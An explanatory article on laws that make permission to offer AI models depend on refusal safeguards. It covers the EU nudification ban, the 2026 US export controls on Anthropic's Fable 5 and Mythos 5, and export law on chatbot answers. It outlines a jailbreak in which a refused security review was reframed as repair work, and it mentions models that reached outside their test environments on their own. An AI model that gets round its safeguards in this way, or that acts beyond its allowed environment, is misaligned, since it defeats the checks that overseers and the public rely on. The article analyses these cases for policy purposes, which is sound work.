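# When the law allows an AI model only if it keeps refusing certain outputs

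## What does it mean for permission to depend on refusals?

Some laws and government orders allow a company to offer an AI model only so long as the model, or the software around it, refuses to produce certain things. In the European Union, since 2 December 2026, companies may not offer AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. An app built to undress people in photographs is illegal. A general-purpose image generator may well be able to make such a picture if nothing stops it, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) still allows the company to offer it if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent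 the forbidden images and correct misuse that people observe or report. Two companies could therefore offer the same generator, one lawfully and one not, depending on how well each version refuses.

Similar issues arise in other areas of law. In copyright, the disputed outputs are protected texts, such as song lyrics, that a model has memorised and can repeat. In privacy law, the question is whether blocking a person's data in the outputs is enough when the model may still contain it. Biosecurity policy deals with models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Export law restricts sharing certain technology with foreigners, and a model's answer, or access to the model itself, might count as sharing it. The dependence varies in strength, from refusals being a condition of offering the model to a court merely counting them in the company's favour.

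### The layers of a safeguard

A refusal safeguard is any measure that stops a deployed model from giving a certain kind of output. Much of the refusing happens outside the model. The developer (the company that builds the model) and the deployer (the company that offers it to users, often the same one) usually combine several measures, expecting each to miss something that another will catch. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, uses four for its model Claude Fable 5: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring.

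During safety training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, and the tendency to decline becomes part of its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The model mostly keeps the underlying ability. The EU legislators accept this, since their ban isn't meant to stop companies from developing image generators that are technically able to make the forbidden pictures. Data cleaning, which is also on their list of possible safeguards, works differently. It removes unwanted material from the training data, so the model never sees that material and has less to refuse.

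A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests or the model's outputs during the conversation and blocks those it scores as harmful. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to a less capable model instead, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

Account checks restrict access according to who is asking. This matters a great deal in computer security, because a tester hired by a bank to break into its network may send a model much the same requests as a thief. For Fable 5, Anthropic aims to block such requests from everybody until it can better limit them to people with a legitimate reason. The company also offers the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations. So a deployer can loosen one safeguard if it tightens another, and a regulator who looks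 only at the model's refusals will misjudge the system as a whole.

In offline monitoring, the deployer searches records of past conversations for patterns of misuse. It can then close an account or repair a classifier, but it can't take back answers the model has already given. The EU list includes similar measures, such as abuse detection and "notice and action", a procedure in which people report material and the company responds.

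### How safeguards fail

A safeguard can fail by blocking a harmless request, which is a false positive, or by letting a harmful one through. A harmful request can get through because a classifier misses it or because a user jailbreaks the model, which means deliberately prompting it in a way that defeats its refusal safeguards.

Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, so the model might explain one flaw in one program but still refuse everything else. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviours. Anthropic also describes a minor kind, which gets the model to do something that was probably harmless anyway.

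That minor kind exists because of how Anthropic sets its classifiers. A classifier is least reliable near the line between harmless and harmful, so the company adds a "safety margin" by deliberately blocking many requests that it believes are fine. With a wide margin, an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier still hasn't reached anything dangerous, but there are also more false positives, which mostly affect programmers doing ordinary work. A law that penalises harmful outputs but not false positives gives every deployer a reason to widen the margin.

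Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. The company has an obvious interest in lawmakers accepting this. But if it's true, a law that required zero failures would effectively ban capable models, so a workable law has to accept less than perfect reliability. It also has to specify whether one narrow jailbreak counts as the failure of a safeguard or only as a defect to repair.

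### Four legal forms

A law can depend on a safeguard in at least four ways. They differ in what becomes illegal if the safeguard fails, and when.

| Legal form | What becomes unlawful if the safeguard fails | When |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or release order with conditions | Giving access outside the terms of the permission | On breach of a written condition, or once the authority withdraws the permission |
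| Prohibition with an exception for adequate safeguards | Offering the system | When the system lacks adequate safeguards, even if no authority has acted |
| Safeguards as a fact that helps a defence | Nothing new, but the company has a weaker answer to a claim about particular outputs | When a court weighs the claim |
| Undertaking to a court or regulator | Breaking the promise, if the promise is binding | When the company falls short of what it promised |

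**Licences.** A licensing rule bans an activity by default, then lifts the ban for particular people or companies. The US Commerce Department can impose such a rule on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence for certain exports. *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes these letters as an informal tool and warns that requirements imposed this way can change quickly. Anthropic received one on 12 June 2026. From then on, it needed a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of its Fable and Mythos models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement also covered "deemed exports", meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States.

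As far as has been reported, that letter did not list refusals as a condition. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for giving access without a licence but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Two weeks later, he waived the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place after his department evaluated the risk of the models being diverted. Mythos 5 is the version with fewer refusals, so "safeguards" presumably meant largely control over who got the model. Lutnick also kept the power to change the list or bring back the licence requirement, as The State of AI's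 *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5* notes. Under that arrangement, a failed safeguard would not have made anyone's access illegal unless Lutnick responded with a new letter.

**Prohibitions with an exception.** The EU ban applies without an official letter, so a company that puts a general-purpose generator on the market with inadequate safeguards may be breaking the law before any official has noticed. One bad image isn't enough to show a violation, because the ban covers such a generator only if the forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards against it are inadequate. A business that uses the generator for something else doesn't break the ban, even if the supplier does, because the ban on use applies only to those who use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material.

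**Defences.** In other disputes, no rule makes safeguards a condition of offering the model. When somebody sues over an output, the company points to its filters to show that it took care, or that the user had to work hard to get the result. How much this helps depends on the claim. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), which dates from before the EU ban became law, includes a proposal that companies should not be liable for jailbreaks or misuse by third parties if they have appropriate safeguards and their systems don't explicitly facilitate sexual deepfakes. The ban does less than this. It does not cover general-purpose generators with adequate safeguards, but it leaves criminal law and individuals' remedies under national law unchanged. The filters that decide a case under the ban could therefore be just one piece of evidence when a victim sues over the same image.

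An undertaking is a formal promise, often given by a company to settle a dispute or avoid an order. Its wording sets the standard, which can be stricter than the general law. If a company promised a court that its model would never output a certain text, the company would be in breach the first time the model did so, however good the filter was. Courts can generally punish such a breach as contempt.

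Promises to governments are often looser. After the June letters, Anthropic committed to giving US officials early access to some models and their safeguards, and to notifying them of significant jailbreaks. It did not promise that the safeguards would hold, and nothing in the published commitments makes it unlawful to break them. The commitments may still matter, because the agency Anthropic made them to can impose a licence requirement by letter.

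### Conditions met once and conditions that continue

A company meets a one-time condition before release. Once the model passes the regulators' tests, a later failure doesn't undo the approval. A continuing condition has to stay true for as long as the company offers the model.

The US government's pre-release review appears to be a one-time check, and it isn't formally a condition of deployment. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers of certain advanced models can give the government access for up to 30 days before release. HSF Kramer points out that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government still had not published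 the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

Passing such a check gives limited protection. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its deployment before the release on 9 June. The export controls came three days later. If that account is right, Anthropic had met something like a one-time condition and lost its permission anyway.

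The EU ban applies to placing a system on the market or putting it into service, but it also requires safeguards that can correct misuse discovered afterwards. A good test result on launch day can't show that the safeguards are able to do this.

Continuing conditions are common in other fields. A restaurant, for example, has to stay clean after the inspector leaves. With AI models, such conditions are harder to write and to keep, partly because the product changes. Deployers update their models and classifiers, so the system evaluators tested in June may not be the one people are using in August. Some changes deliberately loosen the blocking. Anthropic says it will keep refining Fable 5's classifiers to reduce false positives, which means letting through some requests that they now stop. Each such change reopens the question of whether the safeguards are adequate, and usually no regulator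 is watching.

A safeguard can also become less effective without anyone changing it. For example, someone may find a new jailbreak that gets past a classifier. The law then has to specify whether the breach begins when the technique first exists, when the company learns of it, or when the company has had a fair chance to respond. The EU legislators tied the duty to correct to "observed or reported" misuse, which suggests that the breach depends on what the company knows. But they also expect the original safeguards to allow for reasonably foreseeable circumvention, so a company can't always defend itself by saying it didn't know about the technique.

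The danger of a capability often depends on uplift, meaning how much the model's help adds to what a person could already do with other tools, and those tools change too. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would rate as severe, assuming no other tool could find it, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Similarly, Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, so a competitor's release can change what needs blocking. A legal condition based on uplift would stay sensible for longer than a fixed list of forbidden tasks, but nobody could check compliance without testing other companies' models too.

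Uplift matters much less for some other outputs. A sexual image of a real person wrongs that person just as much if ten other apps could have made it, and a lyric available elsewhere is still copied when a model reproduces it. A continuing condition for those outputs has to account for changing models and new jailbreaks, but the list of what to refuse can stay the same.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, are the extreme case. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) observes that developers lose control once they publish the weights. They therefore can't repair a safeguard in the copies that other people hold. EU legislators made some allowance for this. When someone gets around the safeguards, the corrective measures need only be reasonable for the system, considering how the company released it, including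 as open source.

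## Why was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn and then allowed back?

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic's widely used AI model Claude Fable 5 off the market after learning that researchers had got past its refusal safeguards. It lifted the controls 18 days later, once Anthropic had added a new classifier and made several promises. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic three letters that month, but he isn't known to have made continued refusal a condition of sale in any of them, though the events may suggest such a condition. Officials also gave several different reasons for what they did.

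### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public. The less restricted Mythos 5 went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives vetted organisations the company's strongest models for defending computer systems. (Glasswing members already had an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which is easy to confuse with Mythos 5.)

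Anthropic expected people to attack the safeguards. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of people working on them by moving staff from other teams. It also began keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards before release. None found a universal jailbreak.

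Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower jailbreak, which got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic and the administration disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, said that a "trusted partner" of both the company and the government had reported the jailbreak, and that officials then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. ANI's *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that "Dario refused". Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned no such request and said that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a potential jailbreak. Both accounts could be true, as the company may have heard a vague warning, looked at the technique and declined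 to withdraw the model over something it considered trivial.

Lutnick's first letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Its licence requirement took effect immediately and covered access by any foreign national, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody and left its other models running. This withdrew a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

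Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and used export controls to impose a general ban. Whether export law gave Commerce the power to do that is a separate and difficult question.

### Was the jailbreak serious?

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, gives the most detailed public description of the Amazon report in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. As far as she knew, she was the only outside expert who had read the report. The researchers took open-source programs with known flaws, plus new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked several models for a security review. When Fable 5 refused, they presented the job as ordinary repair work, and the model did it. Finally, they took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

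Moussouris isn't neutral, since Anthropic gave her the paper privately and asked for her opinion, and she signed an open letter against the controls. But she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, and her description is specific enough that Amazon could correct it if it's wrong.

Moussouris's description conflicts with early press accounts. As Mayer Brown summarises them, the technique gave access to unrestricted abilities, such as finding previously unknown flaws and generating working exploit code. According to Moussouris, the researchers already knew about the flaws, which were either public or planted by the researchers themselves. The accounts may differ on exploit code partly because the same script can be called a test or an exploit. A programmer can check a repair with a script that tries to trigger the flaw and confirms that nothing bad happens. Running that script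 against an unrepaired program demonstrates an attack.

Anthropic also tried the tasks on other models. Less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost no extra help. Anthropic classed it as a minor jailbreak that reached only into the safety margin.

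Sacks based his argument on the model's capabilities rather than on what the researchers had got out of it. Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation, he argued, so it could hardly deny that a jailbreak letting people operate such a weapon was serious. This is a good argument if the jailbreak gave access to the abilities that make Mythos dangerous. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said that it didn't. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and tell it to find all the security bugs, and that Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise. Only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack.

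Sacks replied that neither the trusted partner nor the government shared Anthropic's view, but he gave no technical details in the post that ANI quotes. Officials may have had evidence they couldn't share, or feared that someone would extend a narrow technique into a broad one. The public evidence supports Anthropic's description of the jailbreak better than Sacks's, but most of that evidence comes from Anthropic or a reviewer it picked.

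The open letter added professional support but little new evidence. Stamos led it, and more than 100 people in the security industry signed it within days of the shutdown. According to SC Media, they told Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. In their view, the jailbreak had only made the model review code for security, which they didn't consider an offensive capability. They also complained that the controls had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Defense One (2026). Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories hadn't yet read the Amazon paper.

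### The other reasons officials gave

The jailbreak was not the government's only concern. Transformer relates that one official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Only time or better-defended government networks could have met that concern, not a new classifier. The same official said that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

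Officials also worried about who might get access to the models. NewsTimes reports that the 12 June letter, which Bloomberg saw, cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes. Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) attributes the controls to concerns that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. Unlike the jailbreak, these concerns would explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which already relied more on vetting users than on refusals.

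Anthropic and the administration were already in dispute when the June letter arrived. In late February, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it tried to bar the use of its products in autonomous weapons and surveillance, and the case was still in court. According to CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner said that the administration's hostility to Anthropic and its record of weakening other export controls raised "serious questions" about whether objective security concerns had motivated the new controls. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the controls. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's view that Anthropic's handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust in the company.

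These explanations could all be true, and it's hard to tell from outside how much each one mattered. To get its permission back, Anthropic would have had to repair a safeguard, wait, keep better track of its customers or repair a relationship, depending on which mattered most. Over the next two weeks, it did some of each.

### Mythos 5 returns first

Lutnick's second letter, dated 26 June, followed two weeks of talks that Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes as intense and daily. The letter let approved organisations use Mythos 5 without a licence and also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees. More than 100 US institutions regained access, according to the Washington Examiner. Anthropic described them as cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Lutnick credited the company with "significant progress" and with a commitment to work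 on "protocols and standards", which he didn't specify. Axios noted that it wasn't clear exactly how Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak concerns.

Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government could control Mythos 5 through its list of approved users, but Fable 5 was for anybody with an account, so the main control on it had to be its refusals. This is the part of the episode where permission most plausibly depended on refusals.

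### What Anthropic repaired

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety classifier that targets the behaviour in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. On the rare occasions when the technique still works, the company says, the answer contains too little detail to help an attacker.

The figure applies to one technique. It doesn't mean that Fable 5 blocks 99% of all jailbreaks, or even 99% of the possible variations on this one. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If the failure rate were a full 1% and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic argues that the leaks are harmless and that there are other defences behind the classifier. The company also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws,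 where researchers can submit jailbreaks for review.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, because defenders need a model to find, repair and test flaws. The reported technique has since been blocked, so she was wrong if that counts as a fix, but she was right that it would also affect legitimate work. Anthropic says that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and the company had already given Fable 5 a much wider safety margin than any earlier model. In a later post, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

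It's also unclear how much the repair improved safety. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration in Anthropic's own tests. Unless Opus 4.8 also refuses, a user who asks for what the Amazon researchers obtained may still get it in the same conversation. The repair makes more sense as a guard against someone building on the technique to reach abilities that only Fable 5's underlying model has.

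Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic says they agreed that these were "extraordinarily strong", which appears to include the old safeguards. If so, Commerce's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led the head of their department to act. Strong safeguards can still have a weakness, but then the rating can't be what distinguished the version the government stopped from the one it allowed. The rating also gives other developers no number to aim for.

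### What the letter of 30 June left open

On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide the next day. It had restored access to Mythos 5 only for the approved US organisations, and was still working with the government to restore access for its other partners.

Lutnick tied the withdrawal to three commitments, which Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) sets out:

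- Anthropic will proactively detect and address security risks.
- It will work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing its current and future models.
- It will inform the government of malicious activity.

The commitment to address security risks covers refusal safeguards only by implication. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Spencer Fane and Sobhan, 2026) describes commitments with no blocking rate, no list of outputs that Fable 5 must refuse and no deadline for repairing a jailbreak. The classifier seems to have helped Anthropic regain permission, but keeping it at 99% isn't a published term of that permission. Anthropic's own announcement is more concrete. Besides promising early access and notification, the company said it would assign technical staff to work with government testers, set aside computing power for government research and share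 new safeguards so that officials can test them independently. The specific terms Anthropic agreed with Commerce are undisclosed, so it is unknown how far these pledges match them.

Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose a licence "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The first condition is very broad and could cover a worse jailbreak, a new foreign threat or something else outside Anthropic's control, so the company could keep every promise and still lose its permission. The second is unclear, because the letter doesn't specify whether Anthropic would be in breach if it took three weeks to block another narrow jailbreak. Spencer Fane, a US law firm that advises government contractors, notes that the letter has no criteria for reimposing the licence and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. The letter also doesn't protect the businesses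 that had built products on Fable 5 and lost access without warning.

Anthropic had objected to this kind of discretion from the start. On 12 June it said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. Anthropic is drafting its severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, partly to give governments an agreed standard for when to act.

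### The search for a repeatable process

A voluntary process for reviewing models before release already existed on paper. President Donald Trump had ordered it on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Commerce sent Anthropic the first letter ten days after Trump signed it. Spencer Fane, like the Center for American Progress, doubts that the scheme is voluntary in practice.

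OpenAI's experience that month also supports this. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners instead of the public. It had shown the government what the model could do, and the government had asked it to start small and share the partners' names. Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI as calling this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a "repeatable process for future model releases". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal. No licence requirement for OpenAI is publicly known, and the company may have decided not to wait for one after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The government's known request was about who could use GPT-5.6, not what the model had to refuse.

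The framework that the order called for met its deadline of 1 August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as voluntary tests of advanced models' offensive cyber capabilities before wide release. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it.

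Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a test of what they can do without the safeguards should score them about the same, although Anthropic considered only one of them fit for general release. If the framework tests only capabilities, it wouldn't have settled the argument over Fable 5. It may well also test how reliably a model refuses, but a developer outside the talks can't find out from public documents how reliable those refusals need to be.

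Outside groups have tried to get the framework released. In early September, Protect Democracy, a US advocacy group, sued federal agencies over the undisclosed document, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Five days later, Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had given the group 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly". Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rarely agree on regulation, but both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). The government still hadn't published the framework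 in October.

By then, attention had moved to models that reached outside systems on their own. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models had gone beyond their test environments without a user tricking them into helping with an attack. A classifier that screens users' requests isn't designed to stop that.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a short agreement. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while most other reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it calls for four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during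 training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an outside auditor. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

If a company counted refusal safeguards among its controls, as it reasonably could, the auditor would have to assess them. That would go further than the three commitments of 30 June, which Anthropic made alone and which don't mention an outside auditor. But the reported terms set no minimum standard for the safeguards, so the auditor would judge them against whatever the company had intended.

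The agreement creates no new legal requirements, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start", while Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

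## Can an AI answer be an illegal export?

Under existing US law, a chatbot's answer can probably be an illegal export if it gives a foreigner design information that the government controls. The Commerce Department used a different legal theory in its June letter to Anthropic, treating access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the export, whatever the models' answers contained.

### What the two regimes control

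The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other military items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses.

Both regimes control information as well as goods. The ITAR term is "technical data", which eCFR's *Technical data* defines as information required to design, build, operate, repair or modify a military item. It excludes basic marketing material and the general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. The EAR term is "technology", roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item.

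Sending technology out of the United States in any manner is an export, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Releasing it to a foreign person inside the country, even in a written exchange, also counts and is called a deemed export. The EAR treat a deemed export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The ITAR, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, count every country where the person has ever held citizenship. An Iranian who became a Canadian citizen would be Canadian under the EAR but both Iranian and Canadian under the ITAR, which a chatbot company would miss if it checked only current passports.

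Many exports under the EAR are legal because they need no licence or qualify for an exception. The ITAR are stricter. As Lawfare explains, they require a company to get government authorisation for virtually any export of technical data to a foreign person.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer in Brazil asks a US company's chatbot how to build a component for a military radar. The chatbot refuses, but when she presents the request as a university exercise, it gives her a detailed design.

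The design is probably technical data if it goes beyond what universities commonly teach. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that both regimes define controlled information by what it is useful for, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer or a model wrote it. But a chatbot can produce a convincing design that doesn't work, and wrong information is hard to describe as "required" for building anything.

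**Who is the exporter?** The engineer is the recipient, so Just Security concludes that the company is the exporter, at least when it both developed the model and offers it to users. The EAR define an exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item. Just Security argues that the company fits this definition because it decides which safeguards to build and whom to let in, even if it never decided to send a radar design and no employee saw the answer. This seems right. When someone in the United States emails drawings abroad, that person or their employer is the exporter, but here nobody in the United States other than the chatbot company controlled the answer. The case is harder if another business built the app on top of the model, because the developer and the deployer then each control part of the system.

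The engineer may have broken the rules too. Under the EAR, any act that causes a release of technology "to yourself or another person" needs the same authorisation as an export. As worded, that rule could cover a jailbreak that extracts dual-use technology. A breach by the engineer wouldn't excuse the company, though, and US officials would struggle to penalise an anonymous user in another country.

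**Was the information already public?** The EAR don't control most published information, including information on a website open to all. The ITAR have a similar exclusion for the "public domain", but it covers information available through specific channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research that is ordinarily published. If the chatbot repeated a design from a library book, the company has a good defence.

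That defence weakens if the model combined scattered facts into a new design or worked out a missing step, because the design as a whole may never have been public, even if most of the facts were. An answer also doesn't become public just because anyone can use the chatbot, since the company sends it to one person. The EAR still control machine-ready code for producing certain firearms even after somebody has posted it on the internet, so the exclusion wouldn't cover an answer that repeated such a file.

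Having a filter doesn't undo the violation if a user evades it. Civil liability for exports is strict, so a company can be liable without intending or knowing about the export. Just Security concludes that a jailbreak wouldn't automatically excuse the developer. A filter still helps by preventing other violations. It may also reduce the penalty, because BIS considers the circumstances of a violation as well as the value of the transaction. It should matter most in a criminal case, where prosecutors must prove that the company acted wilfully.

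### What a violation could cost

The maximum civil penalty under the EAR is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. For the main ITAR violations, the State Department's *Department of State 2025 Civil Monetary Penalties Inflationary Adjustment* (2025) gives a maximum of $1,271,078 or twice the transaction value. The government normally raises these amounts each January, but the 2025 figures still apply because that year's shutdown stopped it from publishing the October price data it needed to calculate the increase, as Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) explains.

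For expensive goods, the transaction value matters more than the fixed sum. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) reports that Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed in February to pay about $252 million over unlawful exports to China, reflecting the maximum of twice the transaction value. A chatbot subscription costs far less, so an AI company's exposure would depend mostly on how many violations the government counted. If every answer were a separate violation, 1,000 answers could in theory cost $374 million under the EAR or $1.27 billion under the ITAR.

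Criminal penalties under the EAR go up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation. BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR. It can do this for up to 180 days at a time without hearing from the company first. If BIS considers access to a model an export, an AI company that loses its export privileges could also lose its foreign customers.

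### Would current models give controlled answers?

The Law Reform Institute, whose staff wrote the Just Security article, tested public models from four leading US developers. It worked with an ITAR expert who used to help the State Department decide which items the Munitions List covers. They asked plain questions about several categories of military equipment, without trying any jailbreaks. Every model gave information that would likely count as technical data in at least one category.

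The test doesn't show how often this happens. The article gives no count of questions or success rates, and nobody built anything to check that the answers were correct. "Would likely count" is the testers' judgement, not an official ruling. The institute sensibly keeps the categories secret to avoid showing people where to look, but this means others can't repeat the test. The article appears to predate Fable 5. Newer models may know more and refuse more, so the result could have changed in either direction.

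Just Security argues that developers have no good option. They can't reliably classify answers as the model writes them, because an expert may need hours to classify one piece of information and the result also depends on the recipient. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, be a deemed export to a South African in the United States and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. Users can also lie about their nationality and location. If developers block everything that might be controlled, the model can't answer many ordinary questions in aerospace, advanced manufacturing and other engineering fields, and if they block nothing, they risk strict liability.

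This somewhat overstates the problem, since a developer can block the most dangerous subjects and tolerate some risk on the rest. But under strict liability, even this sensible compromise exposes the developer to repeated potential violations. Just Security acknowledges that "zero-failure compliance" is probably unachievable and recommends that the agencies set a higher standard for the most sensitive technologies than for ordinary dual-use ones. It also recommends that they consider whether foreign models can already provide the same information.

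Developers have a similar problem inside their offices. Foreign employees may use unreleased models that are more capable and have fewer safeguards, so a model's answer to one of them could be a deemed export. This is easier to manage, because the employer knows who its staff are. Universities and defence contractors already use "technology control plans", which combine staff screening, access restrictions and training. An AI company could add a log of what employees ask its models.

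### Could a filter work like encryption?

In one case, export law already makes permission depend on a technical safeguard. Under section 734.18 of the EAR, sending or storing technology abroad isn't an export if end-to-end encryption keeps anyone between the sender and the intended recipient from reading it. The information has to be unclassified, the encryption has to meet a federal standard or be at least as effective, and the sender can't intentionally store the data in certain countries. An engineer who meets these conditions can keep controlled drawings on a server in Ireland without a licence.

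The ITAR version, in eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, requires protection at least comparable to 128-bit security. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and no refusal safeguard is nearly as hard to defeat. A filter also has to recognise a radar design in whatever form someone requests it, while encryption works the same way whatever the data contains.

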